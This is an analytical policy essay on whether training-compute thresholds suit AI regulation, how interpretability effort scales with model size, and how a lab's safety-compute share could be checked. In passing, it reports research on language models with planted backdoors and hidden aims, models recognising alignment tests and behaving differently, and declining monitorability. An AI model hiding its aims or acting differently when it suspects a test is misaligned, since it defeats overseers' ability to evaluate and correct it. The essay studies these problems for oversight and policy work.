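Stepped thresholds let lawmakers match duties to the size of a training run. A single threshold forces them to choose between light duties for many models and heavy duties for few. With steps, they can ask for a little information at 10^25 FLOP, where it is easy to provide, and save the intrusive measures for the few runs that cost a billion dollars.

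The thresholds would need regular revision. At the current rate of growth, the largest models move up one step about every 17 months, and every leading developer would soon be on the top step. That is a reason to raise the thresholds or add new ones. But better training methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower them. Biden's order and the EU's Act allowed for changes in either direction, while the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it.

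## Whether training compute is the right measure

A compute threshold is useful only if the models above it differ in some important way from those below it. Most lawmakers want compute to predict danger. For proposals about interpretability, compute must also predict how hard a model is to understand, and it could predict one well and the other badly. Nearly all the published criticism is about how well compute predicts danger, and much of it comes from people who would rather tie legal duties to the company or to what its models can do.

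### Duties that follow the company

The fullest case for regulating the company is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, regardless of the size of any particular model.

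They compare AI companies to banks. American regulators approve medicines one at a time because a medicine doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise many financial companies as a whole because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Many AI risks seem more like the financial ones. A spy might steal an algorithmic secret from a careless developer, or an employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. A company might also let a powerful agent that knows no dangerous biology work with a weaker model that does. Hundreds of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them exceeds the compute threshold.

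Regulating companies rather than models also makes disclosure simpler. A law about models has to define what counts as a new model, which is awkward when developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing ones. Regulators can instead require each company to report regularly on everything it is training, storing or deploying, and to give notice before any decision likely to bring a big gain in capability. Interpretability requirements could then cover models that a company uses internally and never releases.

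A company might try to avoid a rule for companies that spend $1 billion by splitting its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, such a split would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, because the rule would then miss many of the developers that matter.

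### Duties that follow ability

A trigger based on ability counts every improvement, whether it comes from more compute, better algorithms or longer thinking. The forum proposal for safety spending at 205 ECI points uses such a trigger. Kaplan also wants developers to track more than one measure. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, Anthropic plans to track general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The second is much closer to the concerns of interpretability researchers than any count of operations.

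A trigger based on dangerous properties is hard to apply before a model exists to be tested, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it also gives developers a reason not to look for those properties. This could be particularly bad for interpretability, because a team that found signs of deception inside a model would bring new legal duties on its employer. A general index such as the ECI mostly avoids that problem, since outsiders can run many of the benchmarks once a model is public.

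But a benchmark score depends on how much the model is allowed to write before it answers. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, suggested in a December 5 note that models differ in how well they use extra output. If that is right, raising the output limit could change which of two models scores higher, so a law with an ECI trigger would have to specify the limit too.

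### Better algorithms

More efficient training methods let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. By then, models as capable as those California's law was written for would take only slightly more compute than the EU's lower threshold.

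Small models may not benefit that fast, because many improvements work better in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. This makes hobbyists and university groups somewhat less of a concern, but a company training just under 10^25 FLOP would still get most of the gain.

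METR's Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold speed-up in the fall of OpenAI's pretraining loss. If the speed-up came mainly from more compute, compute thresholds still work, but if it came mainly from better methods, a fixed threshold is becoming outdated faster than before.

People who follow the field explain the recent progress differently. The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, the company fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research to a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, and quickly scaled up with compute it already had. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Both explanations could be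 partly right.

There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. The test text is also all code, which recent models train on more heavily, but this may matter little. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix for 19 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and got similar results with each.

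Techkoll reports that the ECI shows no break in trend matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR offers its idea about extra output as a possible explanation for the mismatch, and says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. For now, the loss data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence about how much ability a given amount of compute now produces.

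### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

The evidence against relying on pretraining is stronger. These figures, which oaoage takes from Kaplan's article, compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
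| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was a larger model and predicts text better than o3, yet it scores 12 points lower. A rule based only on pretraining would have singled out GPT-4.5 instead of the higher-scoring o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show a smaller gap, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss.

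Ability also sped up while pretraining, at least at OpenAI, barely advanced. The forum writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the top ECI score began rising roughly twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and also credits reasoning models.

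Ivanov's study estimates how much ability grows without more pretraining. It fits a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model (the model before post-training). Across 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, the formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score still rises by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the overall rate of improvement among the best open-weight models (with a 95% range of 35% to 75%). If this carries over to closed models, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially since labs facing a cap would have more reason to work on other ways to improve their models.

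Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become a superhuman AI researcher through post-training. They would still support a cap on loss, but they worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and could then make up the lost progress very quickly if the cap were lifted or broken.

This counts against a compute threshold less than it first appears to, because loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, whereas legal definitions of training compute, such as SB 53's, mostly include it. Ball and Ramakrishnan use "training compute" to mean pretraining alone, so part of their criticism doesn't apply to current laws. However, counting reinforcement learning only partly solves the problem. In 2025, they put post-training at 10–20% of a typical training budget, up from about 1%. If a fifth of the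 compute can add that much ability, a model's total compute is still a poor guide to its ability.

Inference, the computation a model does when somebody uses it, is a bigger gap. A user who lets a model think ten times as long may get a much better answer, though the model's training compute stays the same. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that none of the compute rules in the EU, the UK and Biden's revoked order attaches any duty to inference. Ansari suggests that if a task requires a model trained with 10^26 FLOP to answer in one pass, a smaller model trained with only 10^24 might manage it by reasoning longer or trying many times. OpenAI's Noam Brown went much further in 2024, likening the reasoning approach to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. The amount of training compute that inference can replace surely varies a lot between tasks, and no law could easily set a single rate.

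### Distillation and small models

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The invented company in the stepped-threshold example could do this with its second model, which had a trillion active parameters and took 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating two trillion tokens of worked answers with that model would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Training a student with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including those answers, would take another 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

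Under a law that counts only the student's own training, the student's total is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the compute used to generate the data, as the EU does, raises it to 6.7 × 10^24, still below the 10^25 threshold. The total exceeds the threshold only under a rule that also counts the teacher's training, as the early forum proposal would have done, which brings it to about 2.2 × 10^26. But that rule would cover even a weak student that had learned very little from its teacher.

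Small models have already come close to large ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. They think the "mini" models were probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from distillation. Still, the example shows that a developer can put abilities from its best model into a much cheaper one within months. Ansari adds that some of these compressed models run on consumer hardware, where the cloud companies that might otherwise report large training runs can't monitor them.

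### The exemption in SB 27

California's SB 27 exempts models below 10^25 FLOP from both its cap on research compute and its waiting period. Lifland and colleagues support the bill but call this exemption one of their two main concerns.

During the waiting period, a company couldn't use its newest large model to automate AI research, but it could still use older large models or a new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think algorithmic progress is probably already fast enough for the new small model to beat the old large ones after a wait of several months.

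That is a demanding claim if better algorithms alone have to make it true. Suppose the wait is six months and the best model old enough to use was trained with 10^26 FLOP. For a new model trained with 10^25 to match it, training would have to become ten times as efficient in six months, or a hundred times in a year. At the threefold annual rate assumed earlier, the gain over six months would be only about 1.7 times. But the company could also use better reinforcement learning, and perhaps distil its newest large model into the small one if the bill's wording allows it. A small model also needs less compute to run, so the same chips could run more copies or let each copy think longer. Together, these make the worry seem reasonable, though no published test shows how a model just under the line would compare.

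The compute cap has a similar weakness. If work with smaller models doesn't count as frontier research, a company could move its experiments to those models and report a lower share. The $1 billion spending test that decides which companies the bill covers also counts only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP. A company that spent $3 billion on research, but only $900 million of it on models above that threshold, would escape both mechanisms.

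Removing the exemption would not directly burden small developers, as long as the spending test stayed. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million, so a company with a $1 billion research budget could afford about 90 of them. In practice, the exemption protects the smaller models of very large companies. Start-ups that rent models from those companies shouldn't lose much either, because the bill lets a developer sell access to a new model during the wait.

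Removing the exemption would burden large developers, sometimes needlessly. Their researchers train many tiny models as experiments, filters or graders, and having to wait before using each one would slow ordinary work, including any safety work that the bill's exceptions don't clearly cover. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption, and revising it seems better. The bill could keep an exemption for models well below 10^25 FLOP, but withdraw it from any model that matches the company's older frontier models on an agreed set of tests.

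### Compute as one test among several

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this evidence, because a first filter doesn't have to measure danger exactly. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, gives two further reasons why compute suited regulators. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators can see who is planning one, and scaling laws give them a rough idea of what to expect.

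Caputo expected these advantages to fade because progress in pretraining seemed to be stalling. That now looks wrong, since the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster than ever in 2026. The point about reasoning has held up better. Ansari, who is much more critical of existing rules, still considers compute thresholds necessary as a first screen, and would also monitor how people use the finished models.

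Updating the compute threshold regularly would help account for algorithmic progress. In 2024, a California Assembly committee proposed amending SB 1047 so that a new state body could change the definition of a covered model from 2027. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that officials would have the expertise to keep such a definition current. An easier method would be to reset the threshold once a year to the least compute with which anyone had reached a chosen ECI score. This would handle gradual progress fairly well, but the threshold could be up to a year out of date, and it wouldn't account for gains from longer reasoning after release.

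Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a test of the company alone, but say that combining it with a compute threshold could be a sensible intermediate step. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both a 10^26 FLOP threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold. A company can therefore avoid them by staying under either one, and Brookings, another Washington think tank, reports a worry that companies will do this. If meeting one threshold were enough, a company would have to stay under both, but the law may then cover a small developer with one unusually large model, or a rich company with only modest ones. That would probably do little harm if the duty is to publish a safety framework, but requiring both thresholds is easier to defend for an expensive audit.

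### Danger and difficulty of understanding

None of these findings shows whether compute predicts how hard a model is to understand. Reinforcement learning can make a model more dangerous without adding parameters, and letting the model reason longer can do so without changing its weights. A distilled model may have much of its teacher's ability in a far smaller network, which might or might not be easier to study.

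Training compute doesn't determine a model's size. Under C ≈ 6ND, a developer can use 10^25 FLOP to train a network of 400 billion parameters on about 4.2 trillion tokens, or one of 40 billion parameters on about 42 trillion tokens. A compute threshold treats the two alike, although the first has ten times as many parameters for a researcher to examine. If size is what makes interpretability difficult, a rule about interpretability should probably be based on parameter count as well as compute.

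Loss may be a better guide than compute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training models to predict text. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he expects that as loss falls further, the main methods of checking alignment will work less well and models will become more aware of when someone is testing them. This forecast concerns monitoring, mainly by reading a model's written reasoning, and not directly features or circuits. Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes its models look better on a naive comparison.

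According to Lorica, Kaplan worries that a limit on loss could also push labs to try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Their models could then become harder to trust while staying within the limit.

The best measure therefore depends on the rule. A share rule applies to a company's whole budget, so it makes sense to decide who must follow it at the company level. An audit needs a trigger that everyone knows before training begins, and compute is still the best one available. A condition on scaling is supposed to track how well people understand a particular model, which neither company spending nor training compute measures.

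## Whether larger models are harder to interpret, and what more effort buys

Tying interpretability work to compute makes sense only if larger models take more work to understand and extra work improves understanding. If size made no difference, a fixed amount of work per model would be enough, and its share of compute could shrink as companies grew. No share would be large enough if extra work achieved nothing. Researchers have gathered evidence on both points, but mostly from models much smaller than the ones the proposals are meant for.

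### How many features there are to find

Anthropic's 2024 search for features in Claude 3 Sonnet covered only the middle layer of the network. Its largest sparse autoencoder had a dictionary of 34 million patterns, the source of the figure of over 30 million features. That is about 3% of Amodei's billion or more concepts. The real share is probably lower, because many of the patterns were useless. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that only 12 million were "alive", meaning that they still responded to some text. That lowers the share to about 1%. Both percentages depend on Amodei's billion, which is an informed guess.

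Showing that larger models are harder to interpret takes a comparison across sizes, not just a low share in one model. Gao and colleagues, who worked on interpretability in OpenAI's Superalignment team, trained autoencoders on a series of models of increasing size, all with GPT-4's design and training setup, and allowed 32 active patterns at a time. Rebuilding the activity of larger models equally well took a larger dictionary of patterns, and enlarging the dictionary improved the result less. This is the most direct evidence that difficulty grows with size, although rebuilding a model's activity is only part of understanding it.

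They also measured how much their largest dictionary, an autoencoder with 16 million patterns, missed. When they replaced the activity at one layer of GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. A common alternative measure compares how much this replacement worsens GPT-4's predictions with how much blanking out the layer completely does. On that measure, the same autoencoder scores 98.2%. A company could truthfully publish either number, but the second makes the dictionary look almost complete.

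### No gain from scale in vision models

Autoencoders measure interpretability indirectly, but researchers can also test it with people. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* draws on more than 120,000 human responses about 767 units (small components of a network) in nine image models. In experiments of this type, people see some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then guess which of two new images activates it strongly. If they usually guess right, the unit has a meaning people can recognise.

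None of the nine models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a network from almost a decade earlier. Neither larger models nor larger datasets helped, and the newest models seemed even less interpretable than older ones. The study concludes that improving a model's performance won't by itself make the model more interpretable.

The result counts against the hope that better models will naturally be easier to interpret. It is weaker evidence that they become much harder to interpret. If the average unit takes the same effort in a large network as in a small one, the total work grows with the number of units. The study also tests units one at a time, and superposition makes individual units hard to interpret. The result might have been different for autoencoder features or for language models.

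### Models built to be interpretable

Most interpretability research tries to explain a model after training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead made interpretability part of training. They work for Guide Labs, which develops such models, so they have a commercial interest in the approach looking good.

They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and an AI system to label training text with them. They then added a module between the main network and its output layer. The module rewrites the network's final internal state, h, as a sum:

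h = k + u + ε

Here k comes from the labelled concepts, u comes from further concepts the model learns during training, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to the score of each possible next word. They can also turn a concept up or down without retraining the model.

To see how this design scales, Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model, each with and without the module. For each type, they used four compute levels spanning three orders of magnitude, with four to six model sizes at each level. They measured how well the module detects the labelled concepts, how separate it keeps them from the discovered ones, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well the concepts match their human labels. All four measures improved with compute in both types of model.

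According to Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping them separate, while more training data mainly brought the concepts closer to their human labels. Two models trained with the same compute could therefore differ quite a lot in interpretability, which is another reason to look at parameters and data separately.

Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty as a small, fixed offset in the scaling laws that does not grow with model size. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and 4% at 8 billion, and would make up less than 1% in a frontier model. Their largest model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and took 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Its interpretability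 was also close to the forecast based on smaller models. For example, concepts accounted for 87.6% of its predictions, against a forecast of 91.5%.

These are encouraging results, but they don't show that ordinary models get easier to understand as they grow:

- The 87.6% includes the concepts that the model discovered by itself, which have no human labels.
- The module explains only the last step. If the "Texas" concept contributes to the answer "Austin", researchers can see that it does, but not how the main network got from Dallas to Texas.
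- The library stays the same size however large the model is, whereas a more capable model may well use concepts that nobody put in it.

Steerling-8B is also small, with training compute about 1/130 of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The finding fits Gao and colleagues' result, because their models had no such module. It suggests that developers could change how hard a model is to interpret by designing it differently, which is useful to know before setting a share of compute for explaining opaque models.

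### Carrying findings from small models to large ones

The difficulty of interpreting large models would matter less if researchers could do most of the work on small ones. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, collect evidence that they can, in support of a proposal to make labs release small versions of their models. Most of this evidence concerns steering vectors, which are patterns researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour.

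One experiment started with a model of 0.5 billion parameters that had a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that set off harmful behaviour. Researchers found a steering vector that almost eliminated the behaviour. They then used a small neural network to translate the vector for two larger models with the same kind of backdoor, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 3 billion and a different design. The translated vectors cut the trigger's success rate in these models from nearly 100% to less than 5%. Vectors made for the larger models did better by at most two percentage points. Across seven behaviours, including toxicity and flattery, the translated vectors usually performed within 5–10% of those made for the larger models.

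Another group found that models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters arrange their representations of individual tokens very similarly (a correlation above 0.9). A linear formula was enough to translate one model's representations into another's. The group also moved seven steering vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion. At every strength tested, these vectors changed the larger model's behaviour about as much as its own vectors did. Both experiments cost less than $80 each in computing time.

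So at least some findings transfer, and with little effort. But the largest model steered in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, at most eight times as many as the model the vector came from. Upadhyay and colleagues expect the same to work at 70 or even 700 billion, a much bigger jump. All four work at Martian, an AI company, and one also led the backdoor experiment, so the evidence isn't fully independent of the proposal.

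Researchers also can't use a small model to study behaviour it lacks. If skilful deception appears only in very capable models, as Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies, nobody can find a steering vector for it in a model with a billion parameters. Transfer from small models to large ones probably saves a lot of work on concepts that models of all sizes share, but much less on the concepts that make frontier models worrying.

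### What the tools cost

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides the best figures for how much compute a large set of interpretability tools requires. It has more than 400 sparse autoencoders, which cover every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a few layers of the 27B version. Together they contain over 30 million features, many of them probably duplicates. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that producing the autoencoders took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute a larger model used to produce some of the 9B model's training data. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), gives a figure of over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

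The two figures agree well when checked with the 6ND formula. Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 8 trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × (9 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) ≈ 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Fifteen percent of that is 6.5 × 10^22. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10^22.

On H100 chips running at half their peak speed, 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP would take about 36,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $72,000 at the earlier assumed price of $2 an hour. This leaves out salaries, failed attempts and storage. Storage was considerable, because the team saved about 20 pebibytes of recorded activity, as much as a million copies of the English Wikipedia. Even so, any frontier developer could easily afford 15% of a small model's training compute.

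A set of tools like this is far from complete, though. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that finding all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features with the method it was then using would take vastly more compute than training the model had. Gao and colleagues' findings from GPT-4 help explain why. An autoencoder with n patterns needs training data in proportion to about n^0.65. The compute needed per token also grows roughly in proportion to n, so total compute grows as about n^1.65. Going from 30 million patterns to a billion, a 33-fold increase, would take over 300 times as much compute for just one layer.

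Larger dictionaries are generally better. Gao and colleagues found that they recover more of the concepts researchers expect to find, and that switching off one feature tends to have a narrower effect. But a larger dictionary can lack features that a smaller one has. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, takes 22 safety-relevant features from Anthropic's dictionary of 1 million features and looks for them in the one with 34 million. Only seven turned up in some related form. This is one person's count and partly a matter of judgment, but it is a real worry for anyone who wants to use a dictionary to rule something out. A missing deception feature might mean that the model isn't deceptive, or just that this autoencoder didn't find it.

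Better methods have sometimes helped more than extra compute would have. Gao and colleagues changed how training starts and added a correction for unused patterns, and only 7% of the patterns in their largest autoencoder went unused, compared with about two thirds in Anthropic's. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes tools that follow a feature through several layers. The compute for these tools would normally grow with the square of the number of layers, but more efficient code made it grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The full set of tools covers five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and building it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Even so, it includes tools that span every layer only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion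 parameters.

### Finding planted flaws

A complete map may not be necessary if partial tools can find the flaws that matter. Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise is the best-known evidence that they can. Teams examined a model with a planted flaw, a hidden aim of pleasing the reward model, which is the automatic grader that scores a model's answers during training. They identified the flaw using several techniques, including looking at which autoencoder features were active.

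That success may not carry over to naturally occurring flaws. Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave unusually obvious traces. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 61 small models, each with about a billion parameters. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. Any large difference in how easily a tool found the quirk should therefore come from the training method.

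Szablewski and colleagues used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, which identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. They also made 96 further models by distillation from models that already had the quirk. For those distilled from the 61 original models, the average fell to 16.3%, and for some kinds of teacher model it was under 6%. The quirk was also usually hard to find when they worked it into the original post-training data, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise than adding it at the end.

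No training method was consistently easiest or hardest to detect across quirks and tools. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped in Anthropic's exercise, gave so little useful signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results. The best results from the other tools generally came from comparing the altered model with the original. An auditor of a frontier model would often have no such original, because nobody has a version known to be free of the flaw.

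These models are tiny and their quirks are harmless, so the study can't show whether detection gets harder with size. It does show that a success rate on planted flaws is not very informative unless the flaws are realistic. This matters especially for scaling conditions, because a developer that could pass by finding flaws in test models of its own choosing could choose easy ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways, including by distillation, which produces difficult cases with few resources.

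### Models that suspect a test

The case for interpretability work is stronger if testing models from the outside is becoming less effective. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. In May 2026, it published a report, based partly on interviews with 25 experts, warning that people's ability to oversee AI would probably erode unless developers acted to prevent it (introduced in UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). By December, the institute had found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated" (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

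Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence, much as Hubinger feared in 2023, though a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily have anything to hide.

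Interpretability researchers could help by finding an internal pattern that represents "this is a test", turning it down, and checking whether the model then behaves worse. If it does, the original test overstated how well the model behaves. Researchers would need only one pattern they had good reason to trust, not a full dictionary of features. A developer could report the result in the system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and risks.

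The UK findings are mainly about monitoring, in which one AI model typically reads another's actions and written reasoning. They show that monitoring is getting harder as models become more capable. They don't measure whether features or circuits are getting harder to find, so they support spending more on interpretability but don't show how fast that spending should grow.

### Practical tools or complete understanding

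Researchers disagree about how much of a model anyone needs to understand. One view, associated with Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is that researchers should build partial tools for particular safety problems rather than try to fully reverse-engineer a model. On this view, a probe that catches most attempts at deception is valuable even if 99% of the model's features remain unknown. Such tools can also take fewer resources. Lieberum and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues, who belong to that team, both describe autoencoders as resource-intensive compared with probes and steering vectors. Researchers can also test a practical tool by whether it does its job, while Lieberum and colleagues say the field has no agreed measure of quality for autoencoders.

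Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues for the more ambitious goal of being able to explain a model, trace any problem to its cause and repair it, much as programmers debug software. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it would gain if others agreed. Its main example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and encourage impulsive behaviour. OpenAI's expert testers felt before release that something was off, but they could not trace that feeling to a change inside the model. A set of probes for known problems might well have missed this one too.

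Goodfire also gives reasons to think full understanding is possible. Researchers can record everything that happens inside a model and repeat any experiment, which biologists can't do with a brain. Models often turn out to have an orderly internal structure. A model trained on DNA sequences, for instance, represents where a species sits on the tree of life. And AI agents can take over much of the labelling, so interpretability could speed up as models improve. Goodfire guessed in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers in the world. If so, progress may be slow partly because so few people have tried. Goodfire admits that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain.

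The neglect of interpretability is a better argument for hiring people than for reserving compute. The field is so small that it may not be able to use a quarter of a large company's chips productively, at least until AI agents can do much of the research.

The practical view seems stronger for the next few years, because partial tools already help with auditing and a full map of even a medium-sized model looks unaffordable with 2024 methods. But practical tools can support only modest claims. For example, a good probe could justify saying "we found no sign of this kind of deception". A scaling condition that required a developer to rule out every dangerous aim would need something much closer to what Goodfire wants. The two approaches also overlap. DeepMind's team built Gemma Scope 2 partly to help researchers trace circuits across layers, and a better map would help people decide which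 probes to build.

### What exponent the evidence supports

In the share-rule formula, α = 1 means effort grows as fast as compute. The figures above allow a rough estimate of α for one job, training a sparse autoencoder for every layer of a model.

Suppose a new model has ten times the parameters of Gemma 2 9B and ten times the training data, so that it takes 100 times the compute. If its extra parameters make the network wider and deeper in equal measure, width and depth each grow about 2.2-fold. The cost of an autoencoder is proportional to the network's width, the number of patterns in the dictionary and the number of tokens used to train it. Assume that the number of tokens follows the n^0.65 trend from GPT-4, and start from Gemma Scope's 15%. The result then depends on how many more features the larger model has:

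| Features per layer in the larger model | Compute for the autoencoders | Share of training compute | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number | 4.6 times as much | 0.7% | 0.33 |
| 2.2 times as many (in line with width) | 16 times | 2.5% | 0.61 |
| 10 times as many (in line with parameters) | About 210 times | 31% | 1.16 |

A constant share would be just right if the larger model had about 6.4 times as many features per layer. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the number grows with model size, but don't show whether it grows that fast. They also expect the n^0.65 trend to break eventually, because there would otherwise be too little data to learn each pattern. That would raise α.

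In practice, DeepMind has stayed near the top row. The autoencoders that Gemma Scope 2 provides for every layer come in the same two sizes, about 16,000 and 256,000 patterns, for both the 270-million-parameter model and the 27-billion-parameter one. Using the same sizes limits the compute needed, but the autoencoders may capture a smaller part of the larger model. Guide Labs' module has a similarly low α of roughly 0.67, since with a fixed library of concepts its training compute would rise about 22-fold in the same example.

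These estimates cover only the compute for building tools. They leave out the work of labelling features, tracing circuits and deciding whether the results show that a model is safe. That work may be harder, and nobody has measured it across model sizes. Using these estimates to measure interpretability also assumes that having a dictionary of features means understanding the model. Very little can therefore be ruled out, and α could be well below 1 for a fixed set of practical tools and above 1 for something like a complete map. The evidence gives no particular support to α = 1, the value implied by a constant share.

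Gan's model has a related gap because it assumes how quickly safety work produces benefits. The experiments here show that extra effort often helps, but they don't establish a consistent rate of improvement. To set a defensible number, a lawmaker could start from a specific job instead of a percentage and require enough compute to do that job for each new model. The job could be, for example, to train autoencoders for every layer and build a set of probes that work on realistic planted flaws.

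## Whether a lab's safety share can be defined and checked

A company required to devote a percentage of its compute to safety, or enough compute to do a particular job, has to be able to show how much it used. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives a fairly hopeful assessment of this, because inspectors can measure compute and only a few companies have enough of it for frontier work. Anthropic likewise calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D (quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). But someone also has to decide which chip-hours were for safety, which is harder than adding them up.

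### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

So far only Anthropic seems to have published a measurement of its safety share. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, gave figures for how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Safety research took 6% of the compute used for AI R&D between July 13 and 20, according to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the post, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. An automatic classifier sorted the work into categories.

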